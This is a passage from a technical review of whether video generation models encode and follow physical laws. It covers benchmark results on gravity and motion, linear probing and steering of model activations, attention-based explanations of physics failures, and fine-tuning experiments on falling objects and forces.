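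If both balls paused in the air before falling normally, they would also land late and in the wrong ratio. The last column of the table rules out this explanation. Thozhiyoor and colleagues timed how long the lower ball took to reach the ground and how long the higher ball took to fall the same distance. Subtracting one time from the other cancels any pause the balls share, so the difference should be zero. On average, the higher ball took 6.71 frames longer in Veo 3's clips, more than a quarter of a second, and 4.22 frames less in Wan 5B's. Two identical balls in one scene were falling at different rates, which no choice of scale or playback speed can explain.

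The study suggests several possible causes, including slow-motion footage in the training data, compression that smooths out rapid changes, and training that rewards attractive clips. It tested none of them, and outsiders can't test the first without access to the training data. Slow-motion footage would explain only the low average, since two balls in a real slow-motion video still fall together.

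Thozhiyoor and colleagues also conclude that larger models do worse. Their results support this for Cosmos but hardly for Wan. The two Wan models had nearly the same median gravity, and the larger one's lag was smaller on average and varied much less.

### Extending the two-object test

*Principia*, by the same team, applies this idea to eight kinds of motion, using real recordings for the opening frames. Two balls should rebound to the same fraction of their starting heights, for example, and the periods of two pendulums should differ by the square root of the ratio of their lengths. For most tests, the law says that two quantities $a$ and $b$ must be equal, and the score is

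$$S=1-\frac{|a-b|}{|a|+|b|},$$

which is 1 when they match. Wan 2.2 14B scored 0.419 overall, Google's Gemini Omni 0.409 and Veo 3.1 0.379. The smaller Wan had 0.205, and the two Cosmos 2.5 models had 0.199 and 0.148. Size helped here: the larger model did better overall in both families, and in Wan's case the score doubled, though not every kind of motion improved.

All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. As with Physics-IQ, the results show that high visual quality doesn't guarantee accurate physics. *Principia* describes the two as nearly unrelated on the basis of these scores, but models with almost identical visual scores can't show whether visual quality and physical accuracy go together.

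The results for different kinds of motion are more informative. Gemini Omni scored highest on friction (0.852) and rolling cylinders (0.784). In the friction test, two blocks of different mass slide down matching slopes and should arrive together. In the rolling test, the travel times of a solid and a hollow cylinder should differ by no more than about 15%. A model that moved both objects in the same way, without following any physical law, would score 1 on the friction test and at least 0.93 on the rolling test. Gemini Omni scored only 0.295 on falling balls, which must land at different times in a definite ratio.

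Every model scored below 0.08 on momentum. In this test, a ball released from higher up a ramp should push a block farther, and the score is the share of scenes in which the distances are in the right order. Guessing would score about 0.5, so scores this low suggest that most clips did not show a usable collision, which is a more basic failure than getting momentum slightly wrong.

### Asking for a particular gravity

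All these tests measure what a model does by default. Khanbayov and Kurban instead asked models for particular physical values to see whether the motion matched. If it didn't, they wanted to know whether the model copied the nearest familiar case, as Kang and colleagues had proposed, or returned to a single default such as Earth's gravity.

The PhysWeep procedure starts with a program that draws a dark disc on a plain background. The generator receives this picture and a prompt that asks for a certain value, for instance by stating the acceleration in metres per second squared. A tracking program follows the disc in the generated clip and fits the relevant law to its path. For a disc in flight, the curvature of the path gives the gravity. If the fit has an $R^2$ below 0.8, the procedure classes the clip as unphysical and takes no value from it.

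They repeated this for requested values inside and outside a range they considered common in ordinary video. They used the same seeds, at least five, for every value so that a difference between seeds couldn't be mistaken for a response to the request. The five types of scene covered gravity, bounciness, friction, spring stiffness, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum.

The procedure worked on clips from a simulator. In 203 measurements, the recovered value increased almost exactly as much as the true one, with a slope of 1.0001. A generator that followed its prompt would also have a slope near 1, while one that ignored it would have a slope near 0.

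For gravity, the slopes were −0.015 for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX-5B and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter, three openly available models. All three 95% intervals included 0 and excluded 1. LTX-Video's slope was reliably within 0.2 of zero, but the data for the other two models are too sparse to show that the request had no effect. LTX-Video mostly left the disc hanging in place, even when the prompt described "extremely strong gravity, like Jupiter".

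CogVideoX's discs followed smooth, believable curves, but the gravity depended on the seed. With one seed it was about 11.4 m/s², varying by only about 0.03, whether the prompt asked for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another seed it was about 7.1 for the same five requests. Averaging over seeds would make the model appear to have roughly Earth-like gravity with some random error, but neither seed produced clips with that gravity.

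Neither hypothesis fits this, because under both the seed should make little difference. The researchers fitted both hypotheses to requests outside the familiar range, leaving out one requested value at a time and predicting it from the rest. Eight combinations of model and quantity had enough usable clips, and both hypotheses failed in all eight.

This test alone is not decisive. A generator that always returned one default value, with a little noise, would also fail it, because the request would predict nothing about the output. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that pure noise would fail too, so they also calculated the share of the variation that comes from the seed. That share was 0.919 for CogVideoX's gravity, and above 0.98 for LTX-Video's gravity and for bounciness in all three models. For the other three combinations it was between 0.176 and 0.511, so the seed did not clearly determine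 the value.

The bounciness results look more like a single default. CogVideoX's balls had a coefficient of 0.97 to 1.00 whatever the prompt asked for, so they bounced back to nearly their original height. DynamiCrafter's had 0.99 to 1.00, apart from one faulty measurement. The seed may account for most of the little variation that remained. Khanbayov and Kurban say the seed selects the physics in two of the three models, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter. The evidence is strong for CogVideoX's gravity but much weaker for DynamiCrafter, where the seed explained only about a third of the variation in gravity.

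DynamiCrafter's friction results differed between seeds. One seed gave a coefficient near 1.8 for every request. Another gave about 4.7 for requests in the familiar range and about 7.6 for those outside it, so the request changed the coefficient, but not correctly.

### What the seed result leaves open

In PhysWeep, the seed sets both the starting scene and the random noise. Two seeds therefore give the model different pictures, and some of the effect may come from the picture, so the experiment has not isolated the noise as the cause. The effect is still a failure of the models, which should produce the requested gravity from any starting position. A simple follow-up would keep the picture fixed and change only the noise.

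The study also rejects only one form of copying, in which the output follows the request up to the edge of the familiar range. Kang and colleagues' models continued a ball already in motion, whereas PhysWeep's main test supplies a still picture and a number in words. A model that ignored the number could still copy by reproducing a different memorized motion for each seed, and its output would look much like CogVideoX's. The range treated as "familiar" is also an assumption.

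Khanbayov and Kurban tried showing the motion instead of describing it, but only with DynamiCrafter. For the disc in flight, they supplied the first frame and a middle frame in which the disc's height depended on gravity. In every usable clip, gravity was near zero. The model did not use the information in this form either, though two separated frames are a less natural input than the continuous opening frames Kang and colleagues used.

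Across all three models and six quantities, only 152 of 1,070 clips (about 14%) passed the fitting test. Some failed because DynamiCrafter generates only 16 frames, too few to show one full swing of the pendulum. Others may have failed because the plain scenes look little like the videos these models learned from. Thozhiyoor and colleagues got usable paths from realistic pictures of sports balls, although those balls also fell at the wrong speed.

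The plainness of the scene doesn't readily explain why the clips that passed agreed so closely. If the picture had simply made the models unreliable, the recovered values should scatter, but CogVideoX repeated nearly the same wrong value for each seed. A second tracking program also agreed well with the first on most of the clips both could follow. The more serious limit is the choice of models, which were small and already old in 2026.

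### The best models of 2026

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in October. They designed 40 tasks, each with a starting picture and a prompt, and generated four clips per task with each of eight models. A program measures angles, times or liquid levels in each clip and compares them with the relevant physical law. As in the two-ball test, most tasks use ratios that do not depend on scale or frame rate.

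The score for each clip, out of 100, combines a consistency rating $C$ with a physics score $P$:

$$S=0.15\,C+0.85\,P.$$

A language model rates each clip's consistency based on whether objects persist and the required events are visible. If this rating is below 80, the physics score counts as zero. A clip that looks perfectly coherent but gets the physics completely wrong receives an overall score of 15.

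Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. CogVideoX 1.5, a later version of a model in the PhysWeep study, came last with 18.81. The gap between Seedance and CogVideoX is a good reason not to assume that Seedance depends on the seed the way CogVideoX does. The test did not include Sora, Veo or Gemini Omni.

The two leaders' scores vary greatly from task to task:

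| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 97.01 | 98.16 |
| Reflection of light | 96.15 | 49.82 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.61 | 0.00 |
| Pendulums with different masses | 80.41 | 72.58 |
| Blocks of different mass sliding | 66.00 | 97.89 |
| Projectile motion | 29.13 | 39.01 |
| Free fall | 29.50 | 25.84 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.37 | 26.06 |
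| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15.00 | 0.00 |

All eight models did well on connected vessels, where the liquid should settle at the same level on both sides. Gao and colleagues suggest that tasks like this are easier because a model only has to produce a stable arrangement to pass. Two pendulums or sliding blocks of different mass should move alike, so a model can also pass those tasks without relating time to distance. Free fall and collisions require the right change of speed, and even the best models did badly on them.

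Free fall is the clearest case, because every clip from every model passed the consistency check. The average score was 26.61, but 12 to 15 of those points came from consistency, so the physics score itself was only about 14 to 17 out of 100. By late 2026, generators could reliably show a ball falling in a coherent scene but could not make it speed up correctly.

Faulty measurement is unlikely to explain such low scores. The measuring program gave an average physics score of 97.53 to 480 animations made to obey the laws exactly, but those animations were flat and clean, and generated clips are harder to track. When the program ranked pairs of generated clips, it agreed with a human rater 51.58% of the time, but the human raters agreed with each other only 56.60%.

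Both *Principia* and the October test average each model's results over several seeds, so these scores can't show whether the best models share CogVideoX's fault. The researchers could check this for falling balls using the clips they already have, by comparing the measured values seed by seed across different heights. Even if a clip showed the wrong value, the network might still have computed the right one internally.

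## Physical quantities inside the network, and whether they drive the picture

Researchers look for a value that the clip does not show by examining the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next while the model processes the clip.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run many clips through a trained network, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and note the true value $q$ of some quantity in each clip, such as a ball's speed. They choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

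$$\hat q = w\cdot h + b$$

as close as possible to $q$, then test the probe on clips they held back. The score is usually

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (q-\hat q)^2}{\sum (q-\bar q)^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reading, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average $\bar q$, and negative for anything worse. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an event is physically possible, the score is the share of clips the probe gets right.

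A high probe score shows that the activations contain the quantity in a simple form. It does not show that the network worked the quantity out, because any clip of a rolling ball already contains its speed. Comparing the score with that of a second probe, trained on the network's input, helps test this. A high score also does not show that later layers use the quantity. A network that draws a moving ball must represent the ball's position in every frame, and a probe may recover speed from those positions even if nothing in the network uses speed to place the ball.

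An intervention tests whether the network uses a physical quantity when it generates a clip. The experimenter changes the activations during generation, keeps the starting noise the same, and sees how the clip changes. If randomly disturbing a layer ruins the clip, the layer was needed for something, but perhaps only for colour or sharpness. It is more informative if pushing the activations toward "rightward" makes a left-rolling ball roll right, since damage alone would seldom make a ball roll neatly the other way. Researchers could apply both methods to a character's goal if they had clips in which they knew the goal.

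### Running the sampler backward

A generator starts from noise, so it has no record of how it would have produced a particular real clip. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, reconstructed such a record for three openly available models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. For a noisy clip $Z_t$, such a model computes a velocity $v_\theta(Z_t,t)$, the direction in which the clip should change. Generation follows these velocities from pure noise at $t=0$ to a clean clip at $t=1$. To go the other way, the team started from a real clip and subtracted the velocity at each step:

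$$Z_{t_k}=Z_{t_{k+1}}-(t_{k+1}-t_k)\,v_\theta(Z_{t_{k+1}},t_{k+1}).$$

This is approximate because it uses the velocity at the cleaner end of each step, but smaller steps reduce the error. After 100 steps back to noise, running the model forward again reproduced the original clip with minor flaws.

Esmati and colleagues took each layer's activations halfway along this path, averaged them over the whole clip, and trained a linear probe on them to separate possible from impossible events. The clips came from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, in which an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape out of sight or pass through another solid. The probes on WAN-1.3B were right 81.27% of the time on average. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a version of the abstract predictor that LeCun prefers to pixel generation, were right 71.36% of the time. A probe on the autoencoder's compressed clips did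 no better than chance.

The order is surprising because *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) had found that V-JEPA reliably distinguished videos that obey physics from videos that violate it, while comparable models that predict pixels performed around chance. But that study measured the error in each model's own predictions, and a model may fail that test even when a trained probe can find the distinction in its activations.

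The transformer computes its activations from the compressed clips, so whatever a probe finds in the activations must have been in the clips in some form, even though probing the clips directly gave chance results. The transformer rearranged the information so that a weighted sum could extract it, which is an achievement, but a smaller one than creating the information.

Esmati and colleagues also showed the models the parabola clips made by Kang and colleagues, and trained probes to read the ball's starting position and speed. The probes recovered position almost perfectly for all three models. For speed, $R^2$ was 0.88 for WAN and at least 0.99 for the other two. WAN had the best score on plausibility but the worst on speed, so neither score measures general knowledge of physics. The team suggests that WAN's narrower layers keep the gist of a scene and lose fine detail, but three models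 that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

The experiments do not quite demonstrate the claim in the paper's subtitle that video models "know more than they show". The team probed the models on complete clips and did not measure the speeds they would have drawn from the opening frames alone. These were also large pretrained models, so the result does not show whether the small models of Kang and colleagues represented the right speed internally while drawing the wrong one.

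The reading depended heavily on how finely the team divided the path. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the reconstructed clip still looked faithful. Using 40 steps restored most of the accuracy, and using a more exact method with 20 steps restored part of it. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to clip, and that adding fresh random noise to a clip takes the network off this path. But these networks are trained on clips with fresh random noise added. Coarse inversion may instead produce noisy clips unlike those used in training, which would make the reading less accurate even if the exact path had no special role.

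To find out which layers matter for generation, the team added random noise to one layer at a time, inverted the resulting clip and used the probe to rate its plausibility. In WAN, which has 30 layers (numbered from 0), noise around layers 3 to 5 reduced plausibility the most, whereas plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22. CogVideoX was also most sensitive to noise in its first few layers, and plausibility was easiest to read at layer 21. LTX was most sensitive near both ends, and plausibility was easiest to read at layer 17.

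The layer that is easiest to read with a probe is therefore a poor guide to where the model determines the motion. The experiment reveals less about physics specifically, because noise in an early layer disturbs everything computed after it, including colour and shape. The probe was also used to judge the results, and it may react to a damaged picture as it does to an impossible event. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and call their results correlational.

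### What a plausibility probe picks up

An object vanishing behind a screen is impossible, but it is also rare in ordinary video, so a probe may be detecting that the event is unusual rather than that it breaks a law of motion. On IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, the same procedure was only about 55% to 68% accurate for every model that Esmati and colleagues tested, and the generators did not clearly outperform the other models.

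*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares LTX-Video with two families of encoders, V-JEPA and VideoMAE, which turn a video into a description and do not generate clips. VideoMAE learns by filling in hidden pixels. The team trained both linear probes and "attentive" probes, small networks that can compare different moments of the clip. The table gives the best results for the largest version of each model, in per cent.

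| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

MVP consists of pairs of similar clips, one possible and one impossible, and a pair is marked correct only if the probe gets both clips right. Each IntPhys 2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and is marked correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would get one scene in six right.

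No model family did best in every test. With attentive probes, V-JEPA led on MVP and VideoMAE led on IntPhys 2. With linear probes, LTX-Video matched or beat the encoders, which largely removes the conflict with Esmati and colleagues, who used linear probes. An attentive probe can also do some of the computation itself. When Punzo and colleagues gave theirs random labels, its score collapsed, so it was not just memorizing the benchmark. However, that control does not show how much of the comparison between moments took place in the video model and how much in the probe.

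The team then shuffled the frames. On MVP, LTX-Video's attentive probe lost 49 of its 84 points, so most of its success depended on the order of events. On IntPhys 2, the attentive probe on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version, scored 60.78% with or without shuffling, so its score cannot depend on the laws of motion in any ordinary sense.

The signal is weaker in generated clips, where the faults are less staged. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) used clips from seven generators, with each clip rated by people for physical common sense, then added noise to the clips and passed them through CogVideoX-2B. In the best layer, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.638, where 0.5 is chance. When the probe was trained on one generator's clips and tested on another's, the AUC averaged 0.538. A general sense of what is physically possible should carry over between generators, but what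 the probe detected barely did.

Tang and colleagues still made practical use of the signal. They trained a small scoring network on each generator's activations, used it to keep the more promising of four half-finished clips, and in some tests also pushed the clips toward higher scores. On PhyGenBench, a test of physical common sense, pushing raised CogVideoX-5B's score from 0.363 to 0.496. On Wan 2.1, pushing did no better than selection alone.

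For CogVideoX-2B, using the physical signal to choose among four clips scored 0.515, compared with a published 0.370 for single clips. But choosing among the four at random scored 0.490, and a random choice should on average do no better than a single clip. Most of the apparent gain must therefore come from differences between the two evaluations, and the physical signal added only about 0.025.

If plausibility and speed both came from one internal model of motion, they should be related inside the network. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for this relation in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction of motion only from about a third of the way through, where they also began to separate possible from impossible events. Yet only 7% to 13% of the subspace that carried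 plausibility overlapped with the one for direction, about as much as random subspaces would.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders do not work like a physics engine, which keeps a few variables and reuses them for every task. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Suppose a network judges an event impossible when a ball's direction suddenly reverses. It would compute that judgment from direction, but the judgment would be the same whether the ball was first moving left or right, so the network would represent the judgment and the direction along different axes.

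Their attention experiment shows that the two abilities do rely on some of the same computations. When the team suppressed attention between nearby patches in those layers, the $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and plausibility accuracy fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed.

The direction of motion was also spread across many axes of the activations. Probes could still decode it after the team removed dozens of axes that carried it. Moving the activations along one axis left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, while moving them along all the axes brought it within half a degree. These encoders don't produce pictures, so the team could check only what a probe decoded from the changed activations.

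### Speed and gravity at the ball

Measured physical quantities are less vague than plausibility. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three larger generators, Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). They simulated a ball rolling, two balls colliding and a ball flying through the air, with 200 clips of each. They added random noise to each compressed clip, gave it to the model along with the clean first frame, and recorded the model's activations in a single pass.

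A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each patch of the clip. Kneifl and colleagues averaged them over the whole picture and, separately, over a disc around the ball that covered 1% to 2% of the patches. The table gives $R^2$ for the disc, with the value for the whole picture in brackets, when signal and noise were equally strong.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
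|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (0.78) | 0.98 (0.74) | 0.91 (0.64) |
| Gravity acting on a flying ball | 0.92 (0.13) | 0.90 (0.23) | 0.61 (0.17) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.58 (0.64) |
| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.03 (−0.04) |

Speed and gravity were much easier to read from the activations at the ball than from those across the whole picture. The total momentum of the two balls was slightly easier to read from the whole picture. In these clips, a ball's size reveals its mass. When the team shuffled the true values among the clips, the probes' scores dropped to chance, so having many activations to choose from does not alone explain their success.

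The gravity result is the most impressive. A probe on the model's noisy input could already predict rolling speed with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.85, which left the transformer little to add. For gravity, the same kind of probe reached only 0.21 to 0.30. No single frame shows gravity, yet a probe on the transformer's activations at the ball at a single moment predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.41 to 0.81. A probe on the clean compressed clip at that moment reached only 0.07 to 0.12. The transformer must have gathered information from across the clip and stored the result at the ball.

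Probes could read rolling speed and direction from inside Wan and CogVideoX even when the noise was about a hundred times as strong as the clip. Probes on the input found neither at that noise level, but the transformer can combine faint traces from thousands of patches. Because Kneifl and colleagues added fresh random noise, their results also count against the idea that a network holds physical information only when the noisy input comes from running the generation process exactly in reverse.

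In the collision clips, a probe could read the balls' speeds after the impact from activations from before it. The probe reached 80% of its usual score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. The models may have predicted these speeds, but the information could also have travelled backward from later frames, because each model had received a noisy version of the entire clip and its attention lets every patch draw on later frames.

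Kneifl and colleagues trained the probes on one setting and tested them on another, to check that they did not depend on peculiarities of one scene. They replaced a wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, or the overhead camera with a side view, and in the collision scene they increased the number of balls from two to five. The probes around the ball often failed when applied unchanged. $R^2$ was negative in 26 of 57 tests, with a median of 0.16. Their predictions still rose and fell with the true values (median correlation 0.896), so the errors were mostly in scale and offset.

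The team therefore kept the probe's weights and fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on ten clips from the new scene:

$$\hat q = a\,(w\cdot h)+b.$$

After this adjustment, the median $R^2$ was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, not far below their scores in the original scenes. Open-Sora's score fell from 0.842 in the original scenes to 0.295. New camera angles lowered the scores most.

These tests changed how the scenes looked but kept the same range of speeds, except where added balls caused more collisions. They show that the probe's speed estimates do not depend on wood grain or roundness, but not whether those estimates stay accurate at speeds outside the probe's training range, the kind of case in which Kang and colleagues' models failed.

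### Making a ball roll the other way

Kneifl and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal representation of direction affects the picture. They took 52 seeds for which a model made a ball roll left, and generated the clips again while changing the activations at one layer during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. They moved each patch's activations about a quarter of the way toward those that a probe associated with rightward motion.

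The ball then rolled right in 45% of the clips from Wan, 35% from CogVideoX and 31% from Open-Sora. Prompting for a ball that rolls right, without pushing the network, worked in 30%, 1.7% and 4% of the clips, respectively. Pushing the network toward "left" never sent a ball to the right, so the reversals were not just a side effect of tampering with the network.

However, the intervention was rough. Even when it pushed toward "left", the direction the balls were moving anyway, the tracking program recognized leftward motion in only 77% of Wan's clips, 50% of CogVideoX's and 33% of Open-Sora's. In the rest, the motion was unclear or the tracker could not follow the object.

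It is also unclear what the push contained. It had a separate set of numbers for each patch at each moment, and a ball rolling right occupies different patches from one rolling left, so the push may have drawn a faint ball along a rightward path instead of setting a variable for direction. Kneifl and colleagues tried averaging the push into a single set of numbers and applying that everywhere, which would be closer to setting a variable, but the video broke down before the ball turned round. They suggest that averaging discards nearly all of the signal, because the ball occupies only a few patches.

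The experiment shows that activations associated with a rightward path can produce one, but it did not yield working pushes for speed, momentum or gravity. It therefore does not establish that the generator uses a ball's speed to determine where the ball goes next.

### Motion settled in the first few steps

If a network has useful information about motion but still produces a bad clip, something must go wrong in between. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the coordinate-based model) looked for the fault in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. Their main example was a basketball that should fall to a wooden floor and bounce.

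They first looked at cross-attention, the part of the transformer that connects the words of the prompt to patches of the video. In the earliest denoising steps, cross-attention linked the word "basketball" to several possible positions in each frame. By about the fifth of 50 steps, a single path remained. The picture was still mostly noise at that point, and the later steps filled in the details.

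Cross-attention consists of many units called heads. The team switched off different groups of them while generating clips. Removing one small group ruined the ball's path, but removing another group, whose attention also traced the path clearly, left it intact. So a head whose attention traces the path does not necessarily control the motion, and neither does a variable that a probe can read.

Self-attention, the mechanism through which patches of the video exchange information, selects between the possible positions for the ball. The model marks each patch's position by rotating the numbers that represent the patch through an angle proportional to that position, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). As a side effect, a patch attends most strongly to patches near the same place in the picture, in every frame. Once a few frames have the ball in the same position, self-attention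 shifts the ball in the other frames toward it.

In one failed clip, the basketball bounced in mid-air and then hung there. At the second denoising step, the strongest candidate for the ball's position in frame 14 was a low one, which was the better option. By the third step, frame 10 had settled firmly on a higher position, and this shifted frame 14 towards a high position too. The high position in frame 14 now scored 0.33, against 0.21 for the low one, on a measure of how strongly positions in different frames select each other.

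Li and colleagues tried to weaken this pull by multiplying height and width positions by a factor below 1 during the first five steps. With a factor of 0.75, two patches that are four places apart count as three apart. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of physical common sense, the model's score rose from 29.45% to 39.94% without retraining. The score of a version with additional training rose from 35.57% to 41.98%. Rewriting the prompts helped more, raising the original model's score to 44.31%, and the two methods together reached 58.89%.

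The improvement supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis but does not prove it, since looser attention might help large movements for other reasons. The detailed tracing also covers only a few examples, but it shows how a generator can have a better position available and discard it. Li and colleagues interpret the better position as the model's physical prior, but it could equally be a memory of how basketballs usually bounce.

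Their account would also help explain why the seed mattered so much in Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, where the gravity in CogVideoX-5B's videos varied from seed to seed. If competition between frames settles the path while the picture is still nearly all noise, chance differences in the noise can determine the result. Li and colleagues studied a different model and did not measure gravity, so this remains a conjecture.

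### The right speed and the wrong prediction

Reading a speed and predicting motion from it are different tasks. Suppose a generator first works out a ball's speed $\hat v$ from the opening frames, then places the ball by

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+g(\hat v),$$

with one frame as the unit of time. A model that has learned the rule has $g(v)=v$. One that has trained on speeds from 1 to 4 and falls back on familiar cases might have $g(v)=v$ within that range and $g(v)=4$ for anything faster. If the ball arrives at speed 6, both models have $\hat v=6$, and a probe would read 6 from both. The first then moves the ball 6 units per frame and the second moves it 4.

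Accurate probes are therefore compatible with case-like output. The probes of Esmati and colleagues and of Kneifl and colleagues test how well a network extracts $\hat v$, and provide almost no evidence about $g$. Even for $\hat v$, the task was easy, because the models received the entire motion, including the frames that a generator would have to predict. Kneifl and colleagues similarly distinguish the physical states that their probes read from the laws that connect those states, and leave open whether the network also has those laws.

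A model can predict orbits accurately without appearing to use Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which a model that had been using Newton's law should learn easily. The transformer's force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. The best-fitting formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

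Vafa and colleagues prefer this kind of test to a probe, because a probe may find many descriptions of a situation in the same activations without showing which of them the model uses. Their test also has a weakness, because further training may fail to reveal a quantity that the model uses in another form.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. The original transformer had 7,000 separate symbols for each coordinate, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. A linear probe could recover position from its representation of those symbols with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples to keep small errors from building up. With these changes, a transformer given a long stretch of past positions predicted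 orbits by fitting an ellipse, while one given only the most recent positions developed representations of force.

Both methods predict an ordinary orbit correctly, and position is useful to both, so finding position with a probe would not show which one a model was using. But if a second star entered the system, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, and only a model that used forces would have a chance of predicting it.

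For the rolling ball, an experimenter could separate $\hat v$ from $g$ by giving a generator only the opening frames of a ball at an unfamiliar speed and probing its activations while it generates the rest. The probe would have to be accurate at such speeds, which the experimenter could check on complete clips. If the probe found 6 in the activations while the generated ball moved at 4, the network would have encoded the speed but failed to use it. If the probe found 4 from the start, the error would have arisen earlier, when the network processed the opening frames. The experimenter could then change the internal speed in small steps and see whether the distance the ball moves between frames changed in proportion, including beyond the training range. The steering experiment of Kneifl and colleagues comes closest to this, but it tested only two options, left and right.

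## Whether more data or special training produces a general rule

A common reply to Kang and colleagues is that a network that encodes the right speed but draws the wrong motion might only need better training. Their models saw a narrow range of speeds, and the training objective did not require them to learn a general law. The models' imitation of training examples may therefore reflect the data or the objective rather than a limit of video generators in general. In *PHANTOM*, for instance, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) suspect that the models fail because they rely mainly on predicting the next frames.

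This reply combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that wider training data will cover the cases that now fail. It may well do so by turning extrapolation into interpolation, but a model trained on speeds up to 12 can handle a ball at 6 and still be no better at predicting one at 20. The second is that an extra training objective can make a model use quantities it already encodes. For the rolling ball, this would correct the step $g(\hat v)$ that turns speed into displacement, so predictions should improve even at speeds missing from the new training clips. The third is that designers can build the law into the system. This works if they know the law, but then the network hasn't learned it.

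### Training on falling objects

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025, a different team from the two Lis above) further trained Open-Sora 1.2, an openly available generator, on 5,000 simulated clips of household objects dropping to the floor. The model received one picture of an object in mid-air and had to generate the fall. On 361 filmed drops, this training reduced the average distance between the object's true and generated positions from 0.175 to 0.076, while the best of seven other generators scored 0.138. Rewarding the model for matching the simulator's optical flow or depth reduced the error further, to 0.067.

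The training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned. More than 5,000 clips brought no further gain, and a model whose denoising network started from random weights could not match these results. Kang and colleagues' pretrained model had adapted badly to their clips, perhaps because flat discs look less like ordinary video than rendered household objects do. Further training can also fail for lack of data. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Video Diffusion Model with Latent Physical Phenomenon Knowledge*, trained a generator on nine clips of each of several fluid simulations and typhoons, tested it on a tenth clip of each, and reported that plain fine-tuning did not teach it the physical laws.

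The filmed drops looked different from the simulated ones but hardly tested new physics, because the simulated camera heights and distances matched those in the filmed set. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate simulated test that extended the drop height from the familiar 0.5 to 1.5 metres up to 2.5 metres, and the distance from the familiar 1 to 3 metres up to 5 metres. Outside the familiar range, the position error rose only from 0.036 to 0.044, but the error in landing time doubled from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds, which is about three frames.

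Landing time is the better measure here, because distant objects cover fewer pixels as they fall. If $Z$ is the distance from the camera, $f$ the focal length and $Y_0$ the starting height measured from the level of the camera, the object's vertical position in the picture is

$$y(t)=\frac{f}{Z}\left(Y_0-\tfrac12 gt^2\right),$$

so the same mistake in metres looks smaller when $Z$ is large.

The formula also shows why the result is hard to interpret. With the camera half a metre above the floor, an object 2.5 metres up and 4 metres away appears at the same height in the picture as one 1.5 metres up and 2 metres away. The higher object takes 0.71 seconds to land and the lower one 0.55. A model that had learned gravity perfectly but placed the higher object at a familiar distance of 2 metres would make it land 0.16 seconds early, unless the object's apparent size or the background indicated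 the true distance. Li and colleagues fairly conclude that the model may not have learned a general law for gravity and perspective together, but the test can't show which of the two it got wrong.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model had less trouble learning gravity than learning how likely each fall was. They trained it on clips with a wider mix of distances, then used the landing time in each generated clip to work out the implied height and distance. The rest of the path consistently matched a real fall from that height. But when they generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures, using different seeds, the landing times for all 50 pictures differed significantly from the distribution that the possible distances should produce.

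### Following a force

In *Force Prompting*, Gillman, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of transfer. They trained an add-on for CogVideoX-5B that takes a force as input. For wind, the input is a strength and an angle. The 15,000 training clips showed only flags, but the trained model could also generate smoke, hair and confetti blowing in the requested direction.

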